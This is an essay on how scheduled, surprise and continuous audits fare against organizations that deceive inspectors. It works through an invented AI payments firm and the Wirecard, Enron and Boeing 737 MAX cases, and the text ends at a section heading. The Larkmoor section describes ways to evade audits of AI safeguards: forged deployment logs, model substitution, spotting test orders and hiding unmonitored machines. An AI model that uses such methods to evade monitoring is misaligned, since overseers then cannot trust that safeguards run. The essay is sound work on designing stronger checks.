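# Scheduled audits, surprise inspections and continuous checks against organizations that deceive their inspectors

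## What does an audit confirm, and for how long?

In an audit, an outside party examines whether an organization's claims about itself are true. In the most familiar kind, an accounting firm collects evidence on a company's published financial statements and gives an opinion on them. Medical devices, food and aircraft have their own inspectors and certifiers, and researchers have begun to design audits for companies that build or run AI systems. Auditors in all these fields look for honest mistakes, but sometimes they also face an organization that knows what they want to see, shows it to them and actually operates differently.

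### Who commissions an audit, and who relies on it

In a financial audit, the company being audited usually hires and pays the auditor, while the people who rely on the result are mostly outsiders. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its standard *AS 1000* lists shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors among those who rely on audits. It places the auditor's duty to protect investors above the relationship with management and requires independence "both in fact and in appearance".

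The company being audited still pays the auditor, and it has the most to hide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models, calls for urgent work on other ways to pay. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit can give, and would have someone other than the company pay from the third level up.

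A board of directors can also order internal checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that reports to the board and can see more than most outsiders. Its weakness is a lack of independence, because the examiners may be employees of the firm they examine.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the degree of justified confidence an audit gives the people who rely on it. Accountants offer two grades, which ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, distinguishes by the work done and the wording of the conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion that the claim is reasonably stated. For limited assurance, the accountant runs fewer tests or uses smaller samples, and concludes only that "nothing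 came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement.

The half-year review of a listed company's accounts is a limited engagement, mostly questions to management and comparisons with earlier figures and industry averages. This is defensible because the same auditor has already done a full annual audit and knows the company's controls. ICAEW points out that auditors may lack this background for other subjects, such as a carbon footprint that one employee worked out on a spreadsheet. A claim about a company's AI agents is closer to the carbon footprint example, because the auditor may lack the same background.

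Neither limited nor reasonable assurance amounts to certainty, or to a verdict on whether the organization behaves well. In ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024), Gill Spaul of the accounting network Crowe Global explains that a reasonable assurance opinion on a sustainability report means the company reported its position properly, not that it is very green. By the same logic, a firm that truthfully declares it has no safeguards could receive a clean opinion on that declaration.

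Deception makes both grades less reliable. The US standard requires reasonable assurance against material misstatement from error or fraud, and auditors are to presume neither honesty nor dishonesty. But under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the companion standard on evidence, an auditor "is not expected to be an expert in document authentication". Auditors must do extra work only when something suggests that a document may not be authentic, so a forgery that raises no suspicion can get through an audit that followed the rules.

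Audits also differ in the time their conclusions cover. An audit of financial statements covers a period's transactions as well as the balances at its end. In an audit of a company's internal financial controls, the auditor checks whether material weaknesses exist "as of" one specified date. This is a point-in-time audit, meaning that its conclusion covers the state of things on one date or during one visit. The PCAOB warns that what an auditor observes in person is also evidence only about the moment of observation, and that people may work differently when watched.

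Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings about AI systems to become misleading within days or weeks. Gomez and colleagues think assurance about a model's behavior goes out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards, while assurance about governance (who may approve a release and who can stop one) goes out of date slowest.

### Frequency, notice and source of evidence

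Anyone who designs a check has to decide how often to carry it out, whether to give notice, and where the evidence will come from. People often treat these as a single decision. The terms "continuous monitoring" and "annual audit" describe only how often a check happens, though the first sounds stricter.

Suppose one inspector reads a firm's own activity log every morning, and another gets the firm's account balances directly from its bank once a year. The first will notice a change within a day if the log is accurate, but will miss it if the firm has falsified the log. The second has strong evidence about one date and none about the other 364 days of the year. Making the inspections unannounced would not fix either weakness.

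Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), a notified body (an organization that certifies medical devices for the European market) must audit the makers of medium- and high-risk devices at least once every 12 months. It must also visit unannounced at least once every five years, following a plan that it does not share with the manufacturer. During the surprise visit, it tests devices or samples from the manufacturing process against the approved technical documentation. It may test devices from the market as well as, or instead of, those from the factory, so that the evidence does not depend on what the factory had ready that day.

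Legislators may soon loosen all three. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a plan to reduce the burden on manufacturers by making surveillance audits less frequent, conducting more of them remotely, and allowing unannounced audits only "for-cause". Remote audits save travel, but the inspector sees the files and camera angles that the manufacturer provides. The plan would also replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. The limit still applied in July 2026, when Taylor reported in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* (2026) that an association of notified bodies wanted the plan amended.

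For financial auditors, PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable party outside the company above the company's internal records, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above copies. More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, which is the problem with the daily reader's log. Outside evidence can also lose its value if it passes through the company first. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to evaluate electronic information that a company received from someone else and then handed over, such as a bank statement that the finance department sends as a file. The auditor has to find out how the company received and processed the information, and then test either the information itself for changes or the controls over its handling. In August 2026, IAASB (2026), which writes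 auditing standards for use in many countries, also published proposed revisions to its standard on audit evidence.

### What "model X with safeguard Y" refers to

Larkmoor Payments, an invented firm, uses AI agents to check invoices for its business customers and send the money. Its AI workforce consists of these agents and any others that do the firm's work out of outsiders' sight. Larkmoor tells its bank and insurer that the agents run on model X with safeguard Y. A safeguard is a trained disposition, filter or monitor meant to stop an AI system from doing harm. Y is a second AI model that reads every payment order and holds the suspicious ones.

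The behavior of Larkmoor's agents depends on their configuration, which is everything that determines how an AI system behaves. One part is the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, also count the standing instructions, tools, sources the system looks things up in, safety filters, generation settings, serving software, hardware, and the routing that decides which machine answers a request. If Larkmoor keeps the same weights but relaxes the threshold at which the monitor holds a payment, it has a different system under the same name.

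Ristea and Mavroudis therefore divide a safety claim into two parts. The first is that somebody tested a configuration and found that it had some property. The second is that people who later use the system under the same name still reach that configuration. For ordinary software, an auditor can support the second part by recording a program's hash, a short code computed from its file. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash, and anyone can compare it later. The name of a hosted AI model provides no equivalent check, and none of the six names that the two researchers tracked over two months proved stable.

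Most such changes are innocent. Anthropic serves its Claude models from three families of chips, and in August and September 2025 three faults degraded their answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another fault corrupted output on only one family of chips. A tester whose requests reached only unaffected machines would have correctly found nothing wrong with those machines, but would have missed the faults elsewhere.

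Settings and instructions can have similar effects. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes, all under unchanged model names:

- On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning, to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a faulty update that made the agent lose its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for over an hour. The fix came on April 10.
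- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code. It removed the instruction four days later.

Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule. Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems, even though the company had full access to its own systems and every reason to find the cause. An outside auditor on a short visit has less access and less incentive.

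So Larkmoor's statement about model X and safeguard Y is a claim about every machine that runs its agents, for the entire time the bank and the insurer rely on it.

### Why a firm might remove a safeguard after approval

Larkmoor's monitor costs money because a second model has to read every order, and it delays each payment until it gives a verdict. The expense and delay are small for one invoice, but the firm handles a great many, and its competitors may not run a monitor. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure among AI developers, where a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower expense. The monitor helps Larkmoor win approval in the audit, but after that, switching it off saves money immediately and has no downside for the firm until somebody notices.

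Refusals add another motive for removing the safeguard. An agent may wrongly decline a transfer to a genuine supplier, and the customer then complains. It may also be right to decline a transfer that a manager wants sent anyway, which gives the manager a reason to remove the safeguard for working as intended.

Two of Anthropic's three changes were meant to reduce delay, which shows how readily a provider adjusts a running system for speed. They were ordinary product decisions unrelated to safeguards, and the company disclosed and reversed them. A system can also change without a decision by the company's leadership. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorized edit to the instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

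### Four ways to pass the audit and run something else

Suppose Larkmoor declares 200 machines that run day and night. Together they run about 1.75 million machine-hours a year, and an auditor who watches five machines for three days sees 360 of them. A small sample can still reveal a problem. If the monitor is off for 5% of all machine-hours, and the auditor checks 60 machine-hours drawn at random from the whole year, the chance of missing the problem is 0.95 to the 60th power, or just under 5%.

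That figure holds only if each reading is true, the sample covers the whole period, the machines behave normally while the auditor checks them, and the pool the auditor samples from includes every machine. A dishonest firm can try to undermine any of these conditions.

Larkmoor can forge the evidence. The auditor asks for the deployment log, which records the model and safeguards that each machine loaded, and an engineer writes a script that produces a clean one. Reading the log daily instead of yearly, or requesting it without notice, does not help, because the script can produce a forged log each time. The auditor needs a record from a party that Larkmoor does not control, or a reading taken directly from the machines.

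Larkmoor can also give the auditor true evidence, then replace model X with a cheaper one the following week. Serving a different model from the one declared or audited is called model substitution. Audit frequency affects this failure most directly, because a yearly audit can leave the swap in place for almost a year and a daily check for about a day. Notice also matters, because a firm that knows the date of the next visit can put model X back in time. The medical-device rules require manufacturers to report substantial changes for assessment before making them, but this works only if manufacturers report them.

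The firm may also recognize the test. The auditor sends fake payment orders to see whether the monitor holds them, but they come from a newly opened account and ask for round sums. Larkmoor routes all such orders to a few well-guarded agents. This is a problem of notice, because any feature that marks an order as a test alerts the firm, as an announced date would. Frequent tests that resemble each other are easier to recognize. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a version that is harder to catch, in which a provider tunes a changed system to give the old answers to the questions a checker is likely to ask. Evidence from real payments helps for the same reason that a device inspector buys samples on the market.

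Finally, Larkmoor can leave part of the system off the list it gives the auditor. Another 40 machines, not on the list, run agents without a monitor for customers who dislike delays. Everything the firm told the auditor about the 200 listed machines is true. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the auditor's mistake of treating a sound finding about one visible system as a finding about the whole organization. Coverage is the share of the organization's real activity that is open to the checks. If all the machines are equally busy, it is 200 out of 240, or 83%. Adding visits or making them unannounced does not raise coverage while the auditor keeps working from the firm's list.

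The remedy is again to change the source of evidence, and also the direction of the search. Accountants distinguish existence (the items on the list are real) from completeness (nothing is missing from it). The auditor tests existence by starting from Larkmoor's list and looking for each machine. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the bank's own record of outgoing payments, and trace each payment to an agent on the list. Payments that can't be traced to a listed agent point to the other 40 machines.

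## How did Wirecard and Enron satisfy their auditors for years?

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments for shops and websites. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, audited it from 2009. EY gave the accounts a clean opinion for every year from 2014 to 2018, according to *Urteil III ZR 438/23* (2025), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. On June 22, 2020, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to a review by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. The company filed for insolvency three days later.

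Enron, an American company that traded gas and electricity, went bankrupt in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts for years. Wirecard's auditor, EY, relied on false documents about money that did not exist, whereas Andersen mostly saw genuine contracts and had advised Enron on how to account for them.

### The route of the missing €1.9 billion

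Wirecard lacked the licenses it needed to process card payments in several Asian countries. It claimed that partner companies there handled the payments and owed it a share of the proceeds. On paper, most of this business ran through three partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug* reports that Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in the Munich criminal trial, said in September 2026 that the court had found no indication that the partner business was real. A second Ostfriesen-Zeitung court report, also headlined *Milliardenbetrug*, names the partners as Al Alam, Senjo and Payeasy. It quotes Oliver Bellenhaus, who managed Wirecard's business in Dubai and has confirmed most of the charges, as calling the company's figures "synthetic fictions" in November.

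A company that invents €10 million in commission from a partner also has to record an asset of the same size, either cash or a claim on the partner. An auditor will ask about a claim that stays unpaid for years, and can easily check cash in the company's own bank account. Wirecard avoided both problems by saying that the partners' money went into escrow accounts that a trustee held for it. It could then count the money as cash although none of its own bank statements showed it. Schirp & Partner, a law firm for investors, argues that these balances belonged under "other assets", and that treating them as cash inflated a figure investors rely on.

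The trustee in Singapore was Citadelle, a small accounting and corporate services firm. Its director, R Shanmugaratnam, issued 13 letters between March 2016 and April 2018 stating that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion of Wirecard's funds in escrow. Citadelle did not maintain such accounts or hold such balances, according to Singapore Police Force's (2022) description of the charges. A court found that he wrote the false letters to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors, according to Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026).

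The money was supposedly at OCBC, a large Singapore bank. *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing* (Kahn, 2020, in Fortune) reports that OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. In 2019 Wirecard said the balances had moved to the Philippines. There was no money to transfer, so the move required only new documents, and EY saw account statements from there too.

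### What EY accepted as proof

From 2016 to 2018, EY relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee to confirm the balances at the bank OCBC. The Financial Times first reported this, and Kahn repeats it. EY did not ask OCBC itself for account information for at least three years, according to a 2020 Financial Times article that also ran in the NZ Herald.

The German parliament opened an inquiry and appointed an accountant, Martin Wambach, to examine EY's audits of Wirecard. His team went through 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including 40,000 emails. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* reports that Wambach found EY had missed signs of fraud risk in the audits for 2014 to 2016 and had accepted executives' verbal assurances on key questions. For 2018, he found that the available data was too coarse to check individual transactions by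 the Asian partners. EY had apparently validated the revenue "only indirectly", through letters in which the partners and the trustee confirmed the balances.

Bloomberg News' *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* cites an unnamed person familiar with the report as saying that EY's evidence came from Wirecard's own verbal or written statements, not from neutral parties such as banks.

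Only OCBC could confirm what its accounts contained. The trustee's letters about money at OCBC were secondhand, and the partners' letters added little because the partners' business was itself what EY needed to verify. Both sets of letters looked stronger than Wirecard's own records because the trustee and the partners were outsiders on paper. But the totals in the two sets would agree anyway if the same people arranged for both.

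EY did have doubts. In September 2016 Wirecard hired it for a separate forensic investigation, called Project Ring, into allegations about the price of three Indian companies that Wirecard had bought. The Bundesgerichtshof judgment gives this sequence of events:

- On March 16, 2017, EY told Wirecard that it lacked adequate evidence for revenue booked in 2015 and 2016, and that it might have to qualify its opinion.
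- On March 29 it threatened again to qualify the opinion.
- On April 5 it gave the 2016 group accounts a clean opinion.
- In 2018 EY's forensic investigation ended early, at the instigation of Wirecard's management board.

EY had noticed a lack of evidence three years before Wirecard collapsed. The parliamentary committee said that, given the documents it had reviewed, it could not understand how EY gave a clean opinion for 2016. This does not show that EY's auditors knew of the fraud, but "deceived" does not fully describe them, because an auditor who knows that proof is missing can withhold the opinion until it arrives.

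### KPMG's special audit and the answer from the banks

In 2019 the Financial Times reported that many of Wirecard's important clients seemed not to exist. Wirecard hired another of the four largest accounting firms, KPMG, to examine the allegations. KPMG finished its *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) on April 27.

KPMG wanted bank confirmations and statements for the trust accounts but did not receive them, according to a passage from its report quoted by Schirp & Partner. To check how many payments the partners had processed, it had to use screenshots from the partners' systems and minutes of quarterly talks, according to another NZ Herald article. KPMG also asked management to declare that it had handed over everything relevant, but management had not made that declaration by the end of the investigation. KPMG complained of waiting months for information.

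Alexander Geschonneck, the KPMG partner in charge, later told the German parliament that "for 2016 to 2018, there was just nothing", meaning no account information and no bank documents. He called KPMG's steps "not rocket science".

Wirecard described the same investigation very differently. The day after KPMG finished, Wirecard (2020) told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. Markus Braun, the chief executive, said there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts" about the account balances. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), published on May 3, said that auditors had verified the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018, and listed the confirmations from partners and trustees among the documents the company had given KPMG. EY had already accepted papers of this kind. Wirecard's statement about KPMG's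 findings was very weak evidence that the accounts were sound, because an investigator who never receives the bank records can truthfully report finding nothing incriminating in them.

The deception ended during EY's audit of the 2019 accounts, when the Philippine banks told EY that the account statements it had seen were fake. According to BTW Media, Wirecard disclosed on June 18, 2020, that EY could not obtain enough evidence for the €1.9 billion and that there were signs of false confirmations. Four days later, its board said the money probably did not exist. EY refused to give an opinion on the accounts, talks about new credit failed, and Wirecard ran out of ways to finance itself.

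### How direct confirmation works, and how it fails

A procedure called confirmation exposed Wirecard. The auditor writes to the client's bank to ask for the balance, and an authorized person at the bank replies directly to the auditor. A senior auditor at a competitor of EY called this "day-one training at audit school".

The procedure protects the auditor only if the request reaches the real bank. Brian Fox, a former accountant who founded an electronic confirmation service called Confirmation, told Kahn that auditors often take the bank's contact details from the client. When he was an auditor, he never checked an address, and nobody told him to. The Italian company Parmalat, which collapsed in 2003 over a fictional $9 billion, had its auditors send a confirmation request to an address belonging to one of its own lawyers.

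A client may also have an accomplice inside the bank, who replies on the bank's real letterhead or from a real bank email address. Fox says the accomplice rarely has the authority to confirm balances, so the client has to steer the auditor's request to the accomplice. Auditing standards require auditors to check the authority of whoever replies, but in Fox's experience auditors seldom do.

Fox's company sends requests through its own network to a verified officer at each bank. This led to the discovery of a $215 million fraud at Peregrine Financial Group, an Iowa commodities broker. Fox sells the service, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm for it, but he admits he knows of executives who deliberately chose obscure foreign banks outside the network. The banks that Wirecard named were not members either.

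Larkmoor's equivalent of Wirecard's trustee would be a consultant who states in writing that the monitor is running. The consultant is an outsider but may know only what Larkmoor has told them. An auditor would do better to ask whoever operates the machines, using contact details that did not come from Larkmoor.

### EY's defense, its punishment and the court cases

EY said that Wirecard was "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud" involving many parties around the world, and that even the most robust audit might not uncover such a scheme. If the partner, the trustee and the company's managers collude, an auditor cannot detect the lie by comparing their stories. But EY's defense explains the false letters better than it explains why EY did not ask OCBC about the account, which the bank says never existed.

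German lawmakers were not persuaded, and in June 2021 they published a 4,500-page report that also blamed the government for poor oversight. Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021) quotes the lawmaker Cansel Kiziltepe as saying that EY "could and should have noticed the accounting fraud".

In 2023 APAS, the German audit regulator, found that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had breached its duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. RTÉ's *EY fined, banned from some audits in Germany over Wirecard scandal* reports that APAS fined the firm €500,000, sanctioned five individual auditors, and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of companies of public interest. Those companies include all listed firms and most banks and insurers. For a firm of EY's size, the ban was probably a heavier penalty than the fine. APAS had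 reported its suspicions to criminal prosecutors in 2020. EY "vehemently" rejected the suggestion of a crime and said its staff had worked professionally and in good faith.

The main criminal trial began in Munich in December 2022 and was nearly over in early December 2026. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mammutprozess* reports that the court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, though further delay is possible. Prosecutors put the damage at €3 billion. Bellenhaus has largely confessed, while Braun and the former chief accountant deny taking part. Braun says that the business was real and that others, led by the sales chief Jan Marsalek, stole the proceeds. Marsalek has been in hiding since 2020.

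Everyone at the Munich trial accepts that there was a fraud, and the judges have shown the defendants sham contracts and forged account balances. No document so far proves beyond doubt that Braun took part, but the chat histories on his phone are missing. The insolvency administrator has found no trace of the missing money. Reports from the trial now put the amount at €1.7 billion, down from the €1.9 billion that Wirecard announced in 2020.

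In Singapore, Shanmugaratnam received a ten-year prison sentence in January 2026. James Henry O'Sullivan, a British businessman who had prompted five of the letters, received six and a half years. Both said they would appeal.

Investors have recovered little. *BGH* (Fiedler, 2025) reports that about 50,000 shareholders registered claims of roughly €8.5 billion against the insolvent company, which had only about €650 million to distribute. The Bundesgerichtshof then ruled that ordinary creditors come first, as *No money for Wirecard shareholders from insolvency estate* (Reiter and Kleinmann, 2026) explains. (Reiter and Kleinmann work for the firm whose team under Wambach examined EY's audits.) The ruling leaves EY as the obvious party for shareholders to sue.

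Thousands of investors had hoped to settle their shared questions about EY's liability in a single model case. In BayObLG's *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025), a Bavarian court held that the applicable version of the model-case law did not cover claims against an auditor over a statutory audit. The Bundesgerichtshof confirmed this in October 2026, which Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) presented as a defeat for the investors who had appealed. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that some of their lawyers still welcomed the ruling, because they can now restart individual suits that courts had suspended. Glade Michel Wirtz (2026), a law firm, describes an earlier decision that likewise allowed one lender's suit against the auditor to resume.

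None of these rulings settles whether EY owes anyone money. The October decision concerns only whether the model case can deal with such claims (Schebitz, 2026, *Wirecard*). A Munich court has declared the 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they materially overstated Wirecard's assets, and it did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged. The insolvency administrator has also won access to EY's files on the audits for 2016 to 2019, so more evidence about EY's decisions may come out.

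### How Enron kept debt and losses off its books

Enron's main tool was the special-purpose entity, a company or partnership set up for one specific task. A parent company normally has to include the debts of an entity it controls in its own accounts. Under the American rules of the 1990s, Enron could leave a special-purpose entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled it and had invested, at its own risk, capital worth at least 3% of the entity's assets.

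Suppose Enron owns a $100 million stake in a power plant and needs cash. If it borrows $100 million, its reported debt rises. Instead, it can sell the stake to a special-purpose entity, which raises $3 million from an outside investor and $97 million from a bank. Enron gets its $100 million and reports no new debt. Suppose Enron has also promised to repay the bank if the plant loses value. It then carries nearly the same risk as before, but the loan does not appear on its balance sheet.

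Enron could hide losses in a similar way. Suppose it owns $100 million of shares in a technology company and signs a contract under which a special-purpose entity will make up any fall in their value. The entity's only asset is $80 million of Enron stock, which Enron gave it. When the technology shares fall to $50 million, Enron records a $50 million claim on the entity, and its accounts show no loss. But the entity can pay only with Enron stock, so Enron's shareholders still bear the loss. If Enron's stock halves in value, the entity has only $40 million to cover the $50 million it owes.

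Enron's board ordered an investigation of these deals in late 2001. Three directors, led by the law school dean William Powers, published their report in February 2002. The Powers report may be biased, because one of the three, Herbert Winokur, had been on the board while the deals went through. It still harshly criticizes Enron's managers and also criticizes the board's oversight.

The report explains how one entity, Chewco, failed the 3% test. Enron set it up in 1997 to buy a pension fund's share in a joint investment for about $383 million, so it needed roughly $11.5 million of independent capital. Barclays, a British bank, supplied nearly all of that through loans described as equity. But $6.6 million of cash from the joint investment served as security for Barclays. Even if the rest counted as independent capital, it came to less than $5 million, or about 1.3%. Enron should therefore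 have included Chewco and the joint investment in its accounts from the start. When it did so in November 2001, it had to add $628 million to its reported debt for 2000 and subtract about $405 million from its profits for 1997 to 2000.

Four other entities, the Raptors, worked like the technology-share example. They did business with Enron through a partnership run by Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer. Fastow made more than $30 million from this partnership and a related one. According to the Powers report, the Raptors helped Enron overstate its earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001.

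### What Arthur Andersen knew

The Powers report says that Andersen was extensively involved in structuring the transactions and deciding how to account for them. Andersen billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. For 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen was therefore auditing arrangements it had been paid to advise on. The report concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities in the audits and had failed to raise its concerns about internal controls with the board.

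Andersen's internal papers show that its partners saw the danger. In February 1999 David Duncan, the lead partner on the account, prepared notes for a meeting with the board's audit committee. In the notes, which a Senate subcommittee quoted in 2002, he wrote that many of Enron's accounting practices "push limits". In February 2001 a group of senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and they kept it. According to an internal email about the meeting, they talked about Fastow's conflict of interest and the scale of Enron's dealings with his partnership, and noted that annual fees could reach $100 million.

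Andersen also had specialists who ruled on difficult accounting questions. One of them, Carl Bass, objected to parts of Enron's accounting, including its treatment of the Raptors. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off the account.

Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had withheld critical information about Chewco, namely the side arrangement that secured the Barclays money. If so, Andersen's failures had more than one cause, since Enron deceived it about Chewco but it went along with the Raptors.

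That fall, as regulators began asking questions, Andersen's staff in Houston destroyed large numbers of documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, too late to save the business.

### The trading floor staged for analysts

Enron also staged activity for visitors. In early 1998 it invited stock analysts to its Houston headquarters and showed them the busy sales floor of a new division, Enron Energy Services. Former employees told The Wall Street Journal in 2002 that much of the activity was fake. The company had brought in about 75 people from elsewhere in the building, including secretaries, and told them to type and talk on the phone while the analysts walked past. Some brought family photographs to make the desks look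 occupied.

Enron staged the performance for analysts, who recommend shares to investors, and not for auditors, so it does not explain how the company's accounts passed an audit. But it shows how easily a company can prepare for a visit when it knows the date and the route. An analyst who came back unannounced the next day would presumably have found empty desks.

### Which other checks would have exposed the frauds?

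A surprise visit to Wirecard's headquarters near Munich would probably have achieved little, because the company had real employees and customers in Europe and always had the trustee's letters on file. An auditor might have learned more by visiting its Asian partners. In March 2019 a Financial Times reporter went to the addresses of Wirecard partners in the Philippines and found a bus company at one and a retired seaman's family home at another. These findings would only have raised suspicion, and an auditor would still have had to ask about the cash.

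More frequent audits would have helped even less if EY had kept accepting the same type of evidence. Shanmugaratnam wrote 13 letters in about two years, and quarterly audits would have required only a few more. If EY had written directly to OCBC, using an address it had found itself, it could have exposed the fraud as early as the spring of 2017, when it was already complaining about missing proof. Wirecard's managers might have responded by naming another bank where they had an accomplice, but recruiting someone with access to a bank's replies is harder than asking a friendly trustee for a letter.

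Enron's auditors could have uncovered the Chewco side arrangement in 1997 by asking Barclays, which knew about the $6.6 million, for all the terms of its loans, including any security. Asking only for the loan balance would not have revealed it, because the balance was accurate.

The Raptors are a harder case because Andersen already had the contracts and a large team working inside Enron's building all year. Surprise visits or more frequent audits would have added little, and more evidence would not have changed the minds of auditors who already understood the deals and approved them. An accountant with no stake in Enron's fees might have judged the same papers differently, as Bass did from inside Andersen, but would also have needed the power to block the audit opinion. Changing who chooses and pays the auditor is one way to provide this, and researchers have since tested it in a field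 experiment in India.

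## How did the Boeing 737 MAX pass certification?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, certified the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX passenger jet in March 2017. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

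Boeing's engineers assessed the risks of an early, weak version of the MCAS flight-control software and later made it much stronger. The safety assessment and the pilot training still reflected the early version. The plane passed certification without forged bank letters like Wirecard's or side deals like Enron's.

### What MCAS did

In a January 2021 statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true, the Department of Justice explains why Boeing created MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, and their size and position made the nose rise in a high-speed wind-up turn. This is a tight corkscrew that test pilots fly for certification and that passengers would not normally experience. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft if Boeing had not corrected the problem.

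MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) countered the rise of the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, explains that MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down when there was no need. The pilots could reverse the movement with an electric switch, but this also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later.

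### Boeing employees who checked for the FAA

The FAA decides whether a new airliner is airworthy and how much training its pilots need. Separate groups with separate managers make these two decisions.

Boeing asked the FAA to amend the 737's 1967 type certificate (its design approval) instead of applying for a new one. Under the rule for such amendments, the FAA examines the parts that change and the parts that the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the 737 NG and fell into neither group, although the new software depended on them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, recommends that regulators also examine the parts that affect a change.

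The FAA does not have the staff to check every detail of an airliner, and American law lets it delegate checks to qualified people outside the agency. Since 2009 Boeing had held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which it chose employees to decide on the FAA's behalf whether its designs met the rules. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked under this authorization. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for five families of aircraft. At first the FAA let Boeing's delegates accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and it handed over more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated those too.

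The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. It did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. The team also saw signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Company procedure required these employees to try to settle questions inside Boeing before involving the FAA's experts.

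### The first hazard assessment

In late 2012 Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. Engineers grade such failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the grade determines how reliable the system must be and how closely they must analyze it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". With that rating, Boeing did not have to trace how a single broken part could cause the failure, and it could design MCAS to rely on one sensor.

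According to KNKT, a failure rated major may have a probability of up to one in 100,000, while a hazardous one must stay below one in 10 million. KNKT roughly estimated the actual rate at one in a million. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 250 MAX aircraft with two sensors each had flown some 500,000 hours, or a million sensor-hours, with one known failure. That rate is low enough for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one, although a single failure is weak evidence for a rate.

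Boeing based the rating on simulator sessions in which it moved the stabilizer as MCAS would and watched how pilots coped. It did not simulate a broken sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. It also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds, one to notice the problem and three to react. These times came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support them. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

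### The change of March 2016

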